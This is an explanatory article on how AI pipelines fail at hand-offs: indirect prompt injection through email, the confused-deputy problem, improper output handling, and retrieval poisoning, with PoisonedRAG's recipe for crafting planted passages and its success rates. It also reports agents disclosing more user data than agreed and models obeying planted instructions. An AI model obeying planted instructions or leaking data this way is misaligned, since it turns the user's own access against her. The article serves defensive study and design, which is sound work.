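# Security failures where AI model output feeds other models, retrieval systems and software

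## Model pipelines, trust boundaries and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation. Most products connect an LLM to other software, such as filters, databases, a search index that finds stored documents and a web browser that shows the result, and often to other models. Each of these parts is a component, and together they form a pipeline. A hand-off is a point where one component's output becomes another's input. Many of the vulnerabilities researchers have reported in AI products occur at hand-offs, where one component accepts another's output without checking it and does something harmful with it.

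Web security has dealt for decades with a similar problem, in which programs treat data as commands. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) criticise most security research on language models for treating the model as the attacker's final target. They argue that in a web application the model is more often an intermediary that carries old kinds of flaws from one part of the system to another.

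### An email assistant, step by step

For example, a user planning an office party might ask an email assistant what the caterers have said about prices, and for a draft reply to one of them. A program turns the request into a search, and the mailbox index returns the best-matching messages. The program pastes those messages into the prompt of a first model, under the developer's instruction to summarise them. (Adding search results to a model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) The program then pastes the summary into the prompt of a second model, together with the user's request and an instruction to draft a reply. The browser displays the draft with whatever formatting the second model gave it, and the user decides whether to send it.

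| Hand-off | What passes | Who may have shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to search index | A search query | The user |
| Search index to summarising model | The text of matching messages | Anyone who has emailed the user |
| Summarising model to drafting model | A summary | The model, and through it every sender |
| Drafting model to browser | A formatted reply | The model, and through the summary every sender |

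Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in her mailbox. Text is untrusted if someone other than the user or the developer could have written it, and a trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. The obvious boundary here is between the search index and the summarising model, where strangers' messages enter the prompt. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a similar boundary in an email case, with a model between an untrusted source and a dangerous operation. The model has trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same context.

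The two later hand-offs are also trust boundaries, because a sender's wording can survive summarising, and so can the effect of an instruction in the message. These boundaries are easier to overlook. The drafting model receives its summary from the product's own summarising model, so a developer looking at a diagram of the system would see two in-house components exchanging text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

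A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. For the summarising model, the context contains the developer's instruction and the messages, joined end to end. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers usually separate the parts with headings or special markers, which are also tokens. These make the model more likely to treat a message as material to summarise, but do not guarantee that it will.

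Older software can keep instructions separate from data. A program that looks up a customer's name in a database can use a parameterised query, which sends the name separately from the query itself. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret anything typed into the name field as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says a language model has no equivalent separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

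Researchers have tried to add a separation between instructions and data afterwards. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* names three approaches: detecting suspicious text, training models to put instructions above anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and marking for the model which parts are data. The agency objects that all three impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The methods can still help, since a model that ignores planted instructions nearly every time is safer than one that obeys them. But the practical difference is large for someone building a pipeline, because a parameterised query gives a guarantee about every possible input, while training and marking only change how often the model goes wrong, and an attacker can keep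 trying different wordings.

### Indirect prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. Early researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing, who would persuade a chatbot to break its content rules or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. The effects would mostly be limited to that person's own session.

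Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or a document, and an innocent user's assistant later picks them up. The attacker needs no access to the victim's device or account, or to the model. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, and that processing such text becomes analogous to running code supplied by a stranger.

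They sorted the ways of delivering such text by how it reaches the model:

- In passive delivery the attacker publishes the text and relies on retrieval, for instance by promoting a web page in search results or placing instructions in a public code repository.
- In active delivery the attacker sends it to the target, and email is their main example.
- In user-driven delivery the attacker tricks the user into pasting the text into a prompt.

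An attacker can hide any of these by putting it in an image, encoding it, or giving the model a short instruction to fetch a longer one.

The email assistant is open to active delivery because a mailbox is meant to receive messages from strangers. Suppose one of the caterers adds a line to her quotation asking any AI system that processes it to mention her competitors' prices in the reply. The user may never notice the line. The search returns the message because it is about catering prices, and the program places it in the summarising model's context next to two competing quotations. The outcome then depends on whether the model summarises the line or follows it as an instruction.

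Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that prompt injection demands little of an attacker. Earlier attacks on machine-learning systems had typically involved powerful algorithms and optimisation. A prompt injection can be a single written sentence, and it may only need to describe a goal, because a capable model can work out the steps. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world versions increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts, more than a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions. The caterer's request is plausible in this way, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would have little to catch, and a human secretary might well have gone along with it.

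Definitions of prompt injection vary somewhat. OpenAI's covers attempts, whether or not the model complies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines it more broadly as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user. Incident counts based on different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

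### The confused deputy

An instruction in a caterer's email can affect the user's mailbox because the assistant reading the email has access to the mailbox, even though the caterer does not. In computer security this is called the confused deputy problem, a term that long predates large language models.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, which held the billing records too. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there.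 The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing information.

The user had no right to touch that file, and no component had malfunctioned. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it but became wrong when the company granted the licence. Someone would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the change.

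Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare first addressed the problem with a new system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using for a given request. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. It could not open a file, such as the billing file, from its name alone.

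In the email assistant example, the caterer corresponds to the user who typed the billing file's name. She is allowed only to put one message in the mailbox, but the assistant has its user's authority to read all of it. If the assistant copies competitors' prices into the reply because she asked for them in her message, it has used its user's access for her purposes.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler does not extend to the fix. The compiler wrote debugging output and statistics at identifiable points in its code, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A language model's next word depends on the whole context at once, including both the developer's instruction and the caterer's message, so there is no line of code at which to separate them. NCSC therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, reporting the agency's advice, adds that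 the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That is true inside the model, but a developer can still use the ordinary software around it to limit which files, accounts and operations a given model call can reach.

### Sinks, provenance and exfiltration

A sink is an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input, such as running a command or executing a database query. In the email assistant, the browser contains sinks because it acts on certain formatting as well as displaying it. An attacker's text can pass harmlessly through several components before it reaches a sink, so the component that let it in may be far from the one that does the harm, and different teams may be responsible for them.

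Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from. An email arrives with a detailed record, including the sender's address and a time, although senders can forge some of this. The search index can pass the record along with each message. The summarising model then turns three messages into one paragraph, and unless the surrounding program keeps the record separately, the drafting model cannot tell which clause came from which caterer. The developer could ask the summarising model to name its sources, but the same messages could influence its answer.

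Exfiltration means sending private data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists it among the aims of prompt injection. The attacker needs a way to get data out of the system as well as a way in. In the catering example, the data gets out if the user sends the draft without noticing the competitors' prices in it. An assistant with permission to send mail could send the draft without her reviewing it at all.

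### Improper output handling

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, includes improper output handling in its ranked list of security risks for language-model applications. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the category as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before those outputs go to other components and systems. Validation means checking that output has the expected form, and sanitization means removing or disarming anything in it that the receiver could act on. OWASP reasons that whoever controls a model's prompt can control its output, so passing that output on unchecked resembles giving users indirect access to whatever the receiving component can do. Its first recommendation is therefore to treat the model as any other user and validate what it sends to backend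 functions.

The category had a different name and number in an earlier edition. OWASP's *LLM02* called it "Insecure Output Handling" and defined it almost identically. Its two common examples were output that goes straight into a system command and output that a browser runs as code. The 2025 entry adds database queries, file paths and email templates.

OWASP (2026) published another edition in August. The entry is now numbered LLM10:2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application-security tools. Invicti reports that the entry fell from fifth place to tenth but now also covers text terminals that act on control codes and display software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output. The rank mostly reflects opinion, because a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of it and data on recorded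 incidents for the rest. The label LLM05 remains common in the literature, and Singh and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, still use the 2025 numbering.

OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which it describes as a broader concern about depending too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of a model's output. A user who books a caterer because the summary gives the price as £400, when the message said £4,000, has relied too much on the model. If the draft contains markup that the browser executes, the fault is improper output handling, even if every statement in the draft is true.

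The two can overlap when software acts on a model's answers without a person in between. Invicti quotes a warning from the 2026 edition, under the heading of misinformation, that when output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". A developer who validated only the format of that call would let through a correctly formatted call based on a wrong answer.

OWASP's definition covers output passed to "other components and systems", which is broad enough to include the hand-off from the summarising model to the drafting model. But nearly all of its 2025 examples and specific remedies are for conventional software receiving the output. The remedies include encoding output as HTML before a browser displays it and using parameterised queries for a database. These work because the receiver has a formal syntax that separates data from commands. The drafting model has no such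 syntax, and no known way of encoding the summary guarantees that the model will treat it purely as data.

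## Why connecting sound components can create a vulnerability

A developer could test the email assistant's two models separately and find nothing wrong with either. The summarising model writes accurate summaries of ordinary messages, and the drafting model turns accurate summaries into suitable replies. Neither test covers the case where the summary includes an instruction from a caterer's email, and the drafting model receives it as if the product had written it.

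### What a hand-off can lose

When one component passes text to another, information can be lost about who wrote it, whose authority it should carry, and whether the receiver should treat it as data or as instructions.

When the summarising model merges three quotations into one paragraph, the summary no longer shows who wrote what. A later component then tends to accept the earlier one's output without checking it, which *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls "trust inheritance". Storage can delay the effect. If the assistant caches the summary and reuses it next week, the caterer's wording re-enters the pipeline without another check.

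Even when a summary correctly identifies who made a request, it can omit who has the authority to approve it. Suppose the summary says that the caterer asked for competitors' prices. She is entitled to ask, but only the user is entitled to agree, and a plain summary has no place to record that. The drafting model can then become a confused deputy and carry out the caterer's request without the user's approval.

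The last loss concerns how the receiver reads the text. The same words, "Include the other quotations", are data if the drafting model reports that the caterer wrote them and an instruction if the model obeys them. A small experiment by Schwarz shows that a slight change in the prompt can change how a model treats the text. He encoded a sentence in Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits, and had three commercial models decode it. When the prompt presented the string as a riddle, DeepSeek V3.2 went beyond the requested decoding in 35 of 100 trials, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8. When the prompt presented the same string as code to analyse, none did so in 300 trials. In a pipeline, the surrounding prompt and the text inside it often come from different developers, so neither developer controls how the model reads the text.

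*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026; both run ZAST.AI, a security company) gives a payment example in which digital signatures fail to remedy lost authorship. A policy gateway approves a transfer to a merchant, whom the request identifies by an alias. An adapter, a component that translates between formats, then replaces the alias with a bank account number and signs the result. If the adapter is faulty or compromised and inserts an attacker's account, the signature is still genuine, because the adapter did produce that output. A check on the type of operation passes, since the operation is still a payment. A single-use permit issued after the adapter runs authorises payment to exactly the attacker's account. No step checks that the account number belongs to the merchant the gateway approved.

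The fault in that example was in ordinary software, not in a model misreading something. The software failed to keep the approval linked to the thing approved, and every later check worked correctly but on the wrong value.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can state this problem with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract says what a component needs from its input, and what it promises about its output if it gets that. Call text trusted if it contains no instructions from anyone except the user and the developer. The email assistant then rests on two contracts:

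- If every message is trusted, the summary is trusted.
- If the summary is trusted, the draft is safe.

Together, the two guarantees imply that the draft is safe if every message is trusted. That inference is valid, and tests might support it, but the condition is false because the mailbox accepts mail from strangers. One untrusted message removes the guarantee on the summary, and therefore the guarantee on the draft. The draft may still be safe, but the developer has no grounds to expect it. The tests both models passed don't provide any, because the condition held in all of them.

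To restore the guarantee, at least one component must have some property that holds even when its input is untrusted. A language model is a poor candidate. Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which reports on this work, tells developers to assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and reveal any private information in that input. Under that assumption, nothing about the summarising model's behaviour can be guaranteed once it receives a stranger's email, so any guarantee has to come from the software around it.

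*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that behaves identically but never makes the requests an attacker injects. A monitor stands between the agent and its tools. If the monitor silently denies every injected request, the injected steps have no effect and the two agents match. The theorem holds only if the monitor is in deny mode in every state after untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor and on a reliable signal that untrusted content has arrived, such as labels that travel with the data.

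Zheng and Yang's contracts also list the fields that must pass through unchanged and the changes a component may make to the rest. Their adapter may replace an alias with an account number only if a trusted directory confirms that pair. In simulated tests, their full prototype let through no harmful effect in 2,560 attacks, while the best version with some checks missing let through 65.6%. They built the attacks from the same catalogue of faults that the prototype checks for. The result is good evidence that leaving out checks weakens their design, but they say it does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

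The argument so far treats a guarantee as something a component either has or lacks, but for a language model the most anyone can usually offer is the rate at which it behaves as required. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, therefore defines its contracts as bounds on the probability that a component behaves, rather than as proofs that it will. Multiplying the components' separate rates to get one for the whole system generally assumes that their failures are independent.

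### Multiplying failure rates

If five components each fail independently 2% of the time, and any one failure spoils the result, the chance that all five work is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the pipeline fails 9.6% of the time. When the failure rates differ, the pipeline's failure rate is one minus the product of each component's chance of working, or 1 − ∏(1 − *p*), where *p* is each component's failure rate.

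Maloyan (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives the equal-rate version for chains of agents. The derivation assumes that errors are independent, that all agents have the same error rate, and that no later agent corrects an earlier one's mistake. He calls the result a coarse upper bound and warns against treating it as a law. The general formula handles unequal rates. The true failure rate is lower if later agents correct mistakes or if errors tend to occur together. As long as each of the five components does fail 2% of the time, the pipeline would fail 2% of the time if they all ran on the same model and failed on exactly the same inputs, and 10% of the time if their failures never coincided. Dependence between failures cannot move the pipeline's failure rate outside that range.

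The bigger problem is that the 2% is an average over the inputs the tester chose, while an attacker chooses her own. If the 2% consists of one style of wording that always works, an attacker who finds it succeeds every time. If each attempt instead has an independent 2% chance of success, sending fifty emails gives her a 64% chance of beating a single component at least once. Maloyan defines one measure that averages over a fixed mix of attacks and another in which the adversary picks the best attack for each input. The second is never lower than the first if the adversary has at least the same attacks to pick from.

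The formula also misrepresents many attacks. It counts the pipeline as broken if *any* component fails, but an attacker often needs several to fail in sequence. For competitors' prices to end up in the reply, the caterer's line must affect the summarising model and then the drafting model. If each model failed independently 2% of the time, that would happen once in 2,500 attempts. But the caterer can write one line with both models in mind, and if the summarising model follows it, the drafting model receives a summary that she has partly written. The risk then depends on how often the drafting model fails on summaries an attacker has shaped. Testing the models separately doesn't measure that rate, so the true risk could be far below 9.6% or far above it.

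More reassuringly, Maloyan proves that adding a deterministic component to the end of a chain cannot make the chain more sensitive to small changes in its input. If a slightly altered email yields exactly the same summary, the draft must also be the same. This is a decent argument for putting effort into the earliest hand-off. But the proof does not cover models that choose their words with some randomness, and Maloyan treats prompt injection as too large a change to count as small.

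### Failures that no single step contains

The formula also has no term for failures that occur when every part works as intended. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies such failures in agents where a guard approves tool calls one at a time.

The paper's main example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why she is busy. In one version of her calendar, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. She is free at both times, and either run on its own complies with her wishes. But comparing the two runs shows that the offer depends on why she is busy, which she never agreed to disclose.

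Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard which checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. Each run is compliant on its own, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm. A more sophisticated guard would have the same limit, because a single run does not contain the evidence. The remaining options are to tolerate false alarms, compare runs, or keep the reasons for busy slots away from the part of the system that writes the offer.

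They then tested nine language models as guards in ten scenarios, each repeated three times. When the models judged step by step, eight blocked none of the 30 leaking runs. Kimi K2.6 blocked 3, hardly more than the 1 in 30 it blocked in a harmless control. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight flagged all 30 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17. All nine had always blocked an openly injected instruction to forward data, so general laxness doesn't explain the missed leaks.

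A second kind of failure, which is easier to catch, occurs when a user consents to each of several small disclosures but not to their total. With no guard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 trials. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose reduced the failures to 20, and one that kept a running total eliminated them. An agent running on Gemma 4 never exceeded the agreed total, with or without a guard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in 80 scheduling trials. The tasks were synthetic and the samples small. The theorem establishes what such a guard cannot detect, and these trials suggest that agents running on different models exploit that gap at quite different rates.

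One agent takes these steps, but the same reasoning applies to a pipeline in which each component checks only its own input. Whole product features can combine in the same way.

### How many vulnerabilities arise at hand-offs

So hand-offs can produce vulnerabilities that component tests miss. But the evidence that many real vulnerabilities arise this way is weaker than people assume when they repeat the claim.

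By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both models and applications built around them. In their review of this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks on whole systems often work better in practice than attacks on the model alone, and that the most effective attacks tend to combine several weaknesses. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. The failure occurred in the hand-off from the model to the rest of the system, which ran the script and let the team extract private user data.

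But the review contains no count of where the faults lay, and its five detailed case studies would not support the claim on their own. In four, the listed weakness is in the model (poor safety training in three and bias in one). The fifth is a video-processing service with an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media tool, which let a crafted video file trigger requests to internal resources. Untrusted input did reach a component with too much access there, but the input was the attacker's file, not a model's output. The cases were chosen to illustrate the review's lessons and its way of classifying attacks, so the four-to-one split is weak evidence too. The review offers the considered judgement of people at one company who have broken many products.

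Schwarz's *Unvalidated Trust* provides less direct evidence than its title suggests, because it tested models without connecting them to other components. Working alone, Schwarz catalogued 41 "risk patterns" and tested most of them on four models, the three commercial ones and a small Microsoft model he ran locally. He made 50 or 100 attempts per model for each experiment in August and September 2025. The models received and produced only text. They had no tools, and nothing acted on their output. Where a pattern involved another component, such as software that reads text out of images, he pasted in the text that component would plausibly have produced.

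This design can show that a model wrongly treats certain text as an instruction, as the riddle experiment did, but not that a connected system would then do harm. Nine of the 41 patterns have no test, including "Unverified Trust Propagation", the pattern closest to the title. Many of the others have little to do with hand-offs. In one experiment Schwarz misspelled a request for a phishing email, and the three commercial models wrote one in 77 to 99 of 100 attempts. The models failed to refuse a bad request from the user, which a chatbot connected to nothing could also do. The catalogue is best read as a list of ways a model can misread its input, some of which matter much more when other components depend on the model.

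Several kinds of selection distort published disclosures. Schwarz notes that the large providers distinguish odd model behaviour from vulnerabilities that affect accounts or infrastructure, and that his own findings counted as behaviour and did not qualify for a reward. A researcher who wants a report to count as a vulnerability therefore has a reason to pursue an injected instruction until it steals data or runs a command, which means crossing at least one hand-off. Firms that sell protection for pipelines have a reason to publicise the same cases. Surveys are also selective. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes ordinary software flaws only where a language model changes the attack's path or impact. This suits the survey's purpose but makes interaction faults look more typical than they may be.

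There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in individual models and neglects the interactions between models, users and their surroundings. If they are right, testers are missing hand-off failures because they seldom look for them. The paper doesn't estimate how many such failures are missed.

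Nobody seems to know which bias is stronger. "Many" is fair if it means that experienced testers find such failures repeatedly, but none of these works supports a claim about what share of all vulnerabilities these failures make up. Scans of real application code come closer to measuring that share, because they at least start from a defined set of programs.

### Whether the fault lies in the model

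Someone could accept all this and still argue that when a model obeys a planted instruction, the fault lies in the model and the hand-off only exposes it. The pipeline delivered the caterer's email to the summarising model exactly as its developer intended, and a model that could tell instructions from data would have summarised her line instead of obeying it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the best support for the objection. It is the source of the agency's view that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

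The comparison with SQL injection worries him because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. By his account it peaked around 2010, when databases were central to many websites but few of those sites were protected. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and it is now rare. He fears that companies are building language models into everything in the same way, and that this time there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent attacks. The agency was once more relaxed about the comparison. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), it had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future".

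Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which still occur but which engineers have largely contained. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory, which an attacker can exploit to run data as code.) David C argues that the two flaws differ, because some processors can tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tag, and a model has nothing comparable. If he is right, the analogy doesn't explain how prompt injection will be contained. The prediction could still be correct, because Bullwinkel and colleagues are counting on layered defences and secure design to make attacks harder, and neither requires a model that never confuses instructions with data.

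David C himself gives the usual reply to the objection, which is that the damage depends on the system's architecture. He reasons that if an attacker can steer a model, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He therefore recommends that developers restrict those tools with ordinary deterministic software, and consider leaving out the language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly argue that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

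Pandey and colleagues' consent experiment partly supports both sides. Without a guard, only Qwen overstepped, so the choice of model mattered. Neither model overstepped with the running-total guard, so the architecture could also prevent the failure. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not have prevented the payment adapter and video service failures, because no model was misled in either.

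For prompt injection, the objection seems right about why the planted text takes effect. It is less useful as advice, because most people who build pipelines buy their models and cannot retrain them, but they can decide what each model is able to read and do.

That control also limits what the assistant can do. David C recommends a rule, which came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should keep only the privileges that party has. Applied strictly to the email assistant, the rule would stop the caterer's trick, because a model reading her quotation could no longer see her competitors' quotations. But it would also stop the assistant from comparing the three quotations in a single context, which is much of what the user wanted it for.

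## Retrieved documents and files that enter the prompt

A search program put the three quotations in the assistant's context. Such a program selects text by how well it matches the question, and the basic design doesn't consider who wrote it. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore try to write a passage that the search will select.

### From document to prompt

Retrieval begins with ingestion, in which a program copies documents into a store. Information about who wrote a document is most complete at this point. It may include an email's sender details, a web page's address or a wiki page's edit history. The developer decides how much of this to keep, and if the program saves only the text, later steps have no record of who wrote it.

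The program then splits each document into passages, because whole documents are often too long to compare with a question or to paste into a prompt. If a caterer's email is 2,000 characters long and the program cuts it every 512, only the first of the four passages contains the line with her name. The developer can attach her email address to all four. That works less well for a long email thread, where a single passage may contain the user's words followed by a stranger's reply.

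Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vector depends only on the text, so a paragraph gets the same vector whether the finance director or a stranger wrote it.

When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines the score of a text *T* for a question *Q* as Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)), where *f* and *g* are the programs that produce the vectors. The formula does not take into account who wrote *T* or who asked *Q*.

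A common choice for Sim is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the results and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors typically have hundreds of entries, but this made-up example uses two. Suppose the question "What did the caterers quote for the party?" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the mailbox holds four passages.

| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
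|---|---|---|
| Planted message that repeats the question and adds a false price | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 |
| A caterer's real quotation | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| A colleague's message about the menu | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| A train timetable | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 |

For the real quotation, the sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and dividing by the vectors' lengths doesn't change it because both lengths are 1. The planted message scores higher because it repeats the question.

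Some systems leave out the division and use the plain sum, called the dot product. A passage can then score well just by having a long vector. If the menu message had the vector (3, 0), its dot product with the question would be 1.8 and it would come first, although its cosine similarity would still be 0.60. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found systems that use the dot product easier to attack, especially when the attacker has a copy of the embedding model. They suggest that this effect of vector length is the reason.

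The system keeps only the *k* highest-scoring passages. With *k* = 2, it would keep the planted message and the real quotation. A program then assembles the prompt by joining these passages to the question and the developer's instructions. (Some products have another model read the material first, as ChatGPT does when it browses the web.) The program can print a sender's name above each passage if the earlier steps kept one, but the name is then just more text in the prompt, and a planted passage can include a false name of its own. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter for planted passages, says that RAG "trusts retrieved evidence by default".

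### What a planted passage has to do

Zou and colleagues set out the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has *M* target questions, and for each question *Qᵢ* she has a false answer *Rᵢ* that she wants the system to give. She adds a set of planted texts Γ to the existing collection *D*, and chooses Γ to maximise

(1/*M*) Σ 1[LLM(*Qᵢ*, *E*(*Qᵢ*, *D* ∪ Γ)) = *Rᵢ*]

*E* is the *k* passages that the search returns, and 1[…] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions that get the false answer.

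The planted passage must therefore meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it is among the *k* passages returned, since the model reads only those. The generation condition is that it changes the answer once the model reads it. These conditions can conflict. An exact copy of the question would almost certainly rank first in the search but contains no false answer, while a persuasive false article might change the answer but rank below better matches.

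Each planted passage had two parts. The first was the question itself, so the attacker needed no access to the search system. In another version, the attacker has a copy of the embedding model and adjusts this part word by word to bring the passage's vector closer to the question's. GPT-4 wrote the second part, about thirty words of plausible text supporting the false answer. The researchers then checked that a model gave that answer when it read the text alone, and tried again if it didn't, which took about two attempts on average.

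The main experiment used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. With five planted passages per question, Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer 97% of the time. Across eight models, the simpler version succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases. The software counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, which would include a reply that rejected it. Checking GPT-4's replies by hand lowered its figure from 97% to 92%.

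The paper's comparisons with other attacks support the idea that both conditions matter. Planting the bare question got the text retrieved every time but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Planting the false article without the question succeeded 69% of the time, because the search often missed it. On a second question set, HotpotQA, the article alone succeeded every time, because the search found nearly all of those articles without the added question.

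These numbers are less surprising because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five. On average, about 4.8 of the five passages in the prompt were hers, so the model had little else to draw on. Zou and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of planted passages among the five and became very high only when more than three were planted. They also tested the attack on an agent that wrote its own search queries, where it succeeded 52% to 72% of the time, depending on the question set.

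The planted text in this attack contains a false claim rather than instructions, and the model repeats the claim because the developer wanted it to report what is in its sources. This isn't prompt injection, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still repeat the claim. The weak point is the step that passes search results to the model, where the system treats text that matches the query well as if it came from a reliable source.

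### Fuller collections and stricter searches

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and a new set of 100 questions. It succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, down from 97% in the original test. They attribute the drop mainly to different model settings, since Google had retired PaLM 2.

They then added more passages with correct answers to make the collection harder to attack. The attack's success rate fell to 11% with a moderate number of additions and to 3% with a large number. In the original collection, the search had returned only one correct passage for most questions, which left four places for the attacker. In the fuller collections, correct passages took more of those places and gave the model evidence to weigh against the false ones.

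The protection seems to come from having several good passages on the same question, because the collection's size made little difference. Zou and colleagues had also tried their attack on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia texts, nearly eight times as large as the first, and it still succeeded 95% of the time. Many private collections lack this protection. A company's wiki may hold a hundred thousand pages but only one on parental leave, so a planted page on that subject would compete with only one other page.

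*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that held up better. The attacker may plant only one text per question, so that text has to be persuasive even when correct passages surround it. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions, and the stronger one succeeded 88% of the time on the original collection, 50% after the moderate additions and 20% after the large ones.

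They also found that a plain instruction to give the false answer, planted together with the question, succeeded 94% of the time on the original collection, compared with 62% for false articles. With PaLM 2, the articles had worked much better than instructions. The difference may be because newer models follow instructions more readily, including planted ones, but the experiments also differed in other ways. All ten models they compared were vulnerable to planted text, though Claude resisted it clearly better than the others.

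Many search systems add a step that these experiments left out. After the vector search finds a few dozen candidates, a second model, called a reranker, reads each one alongside the question and reorders them. The reranker is slower than comparing vectors but better at telling whether a passage answers the question. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on a system that split documents into short passages and reranked the results. With GPT-4o answering, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 13%.

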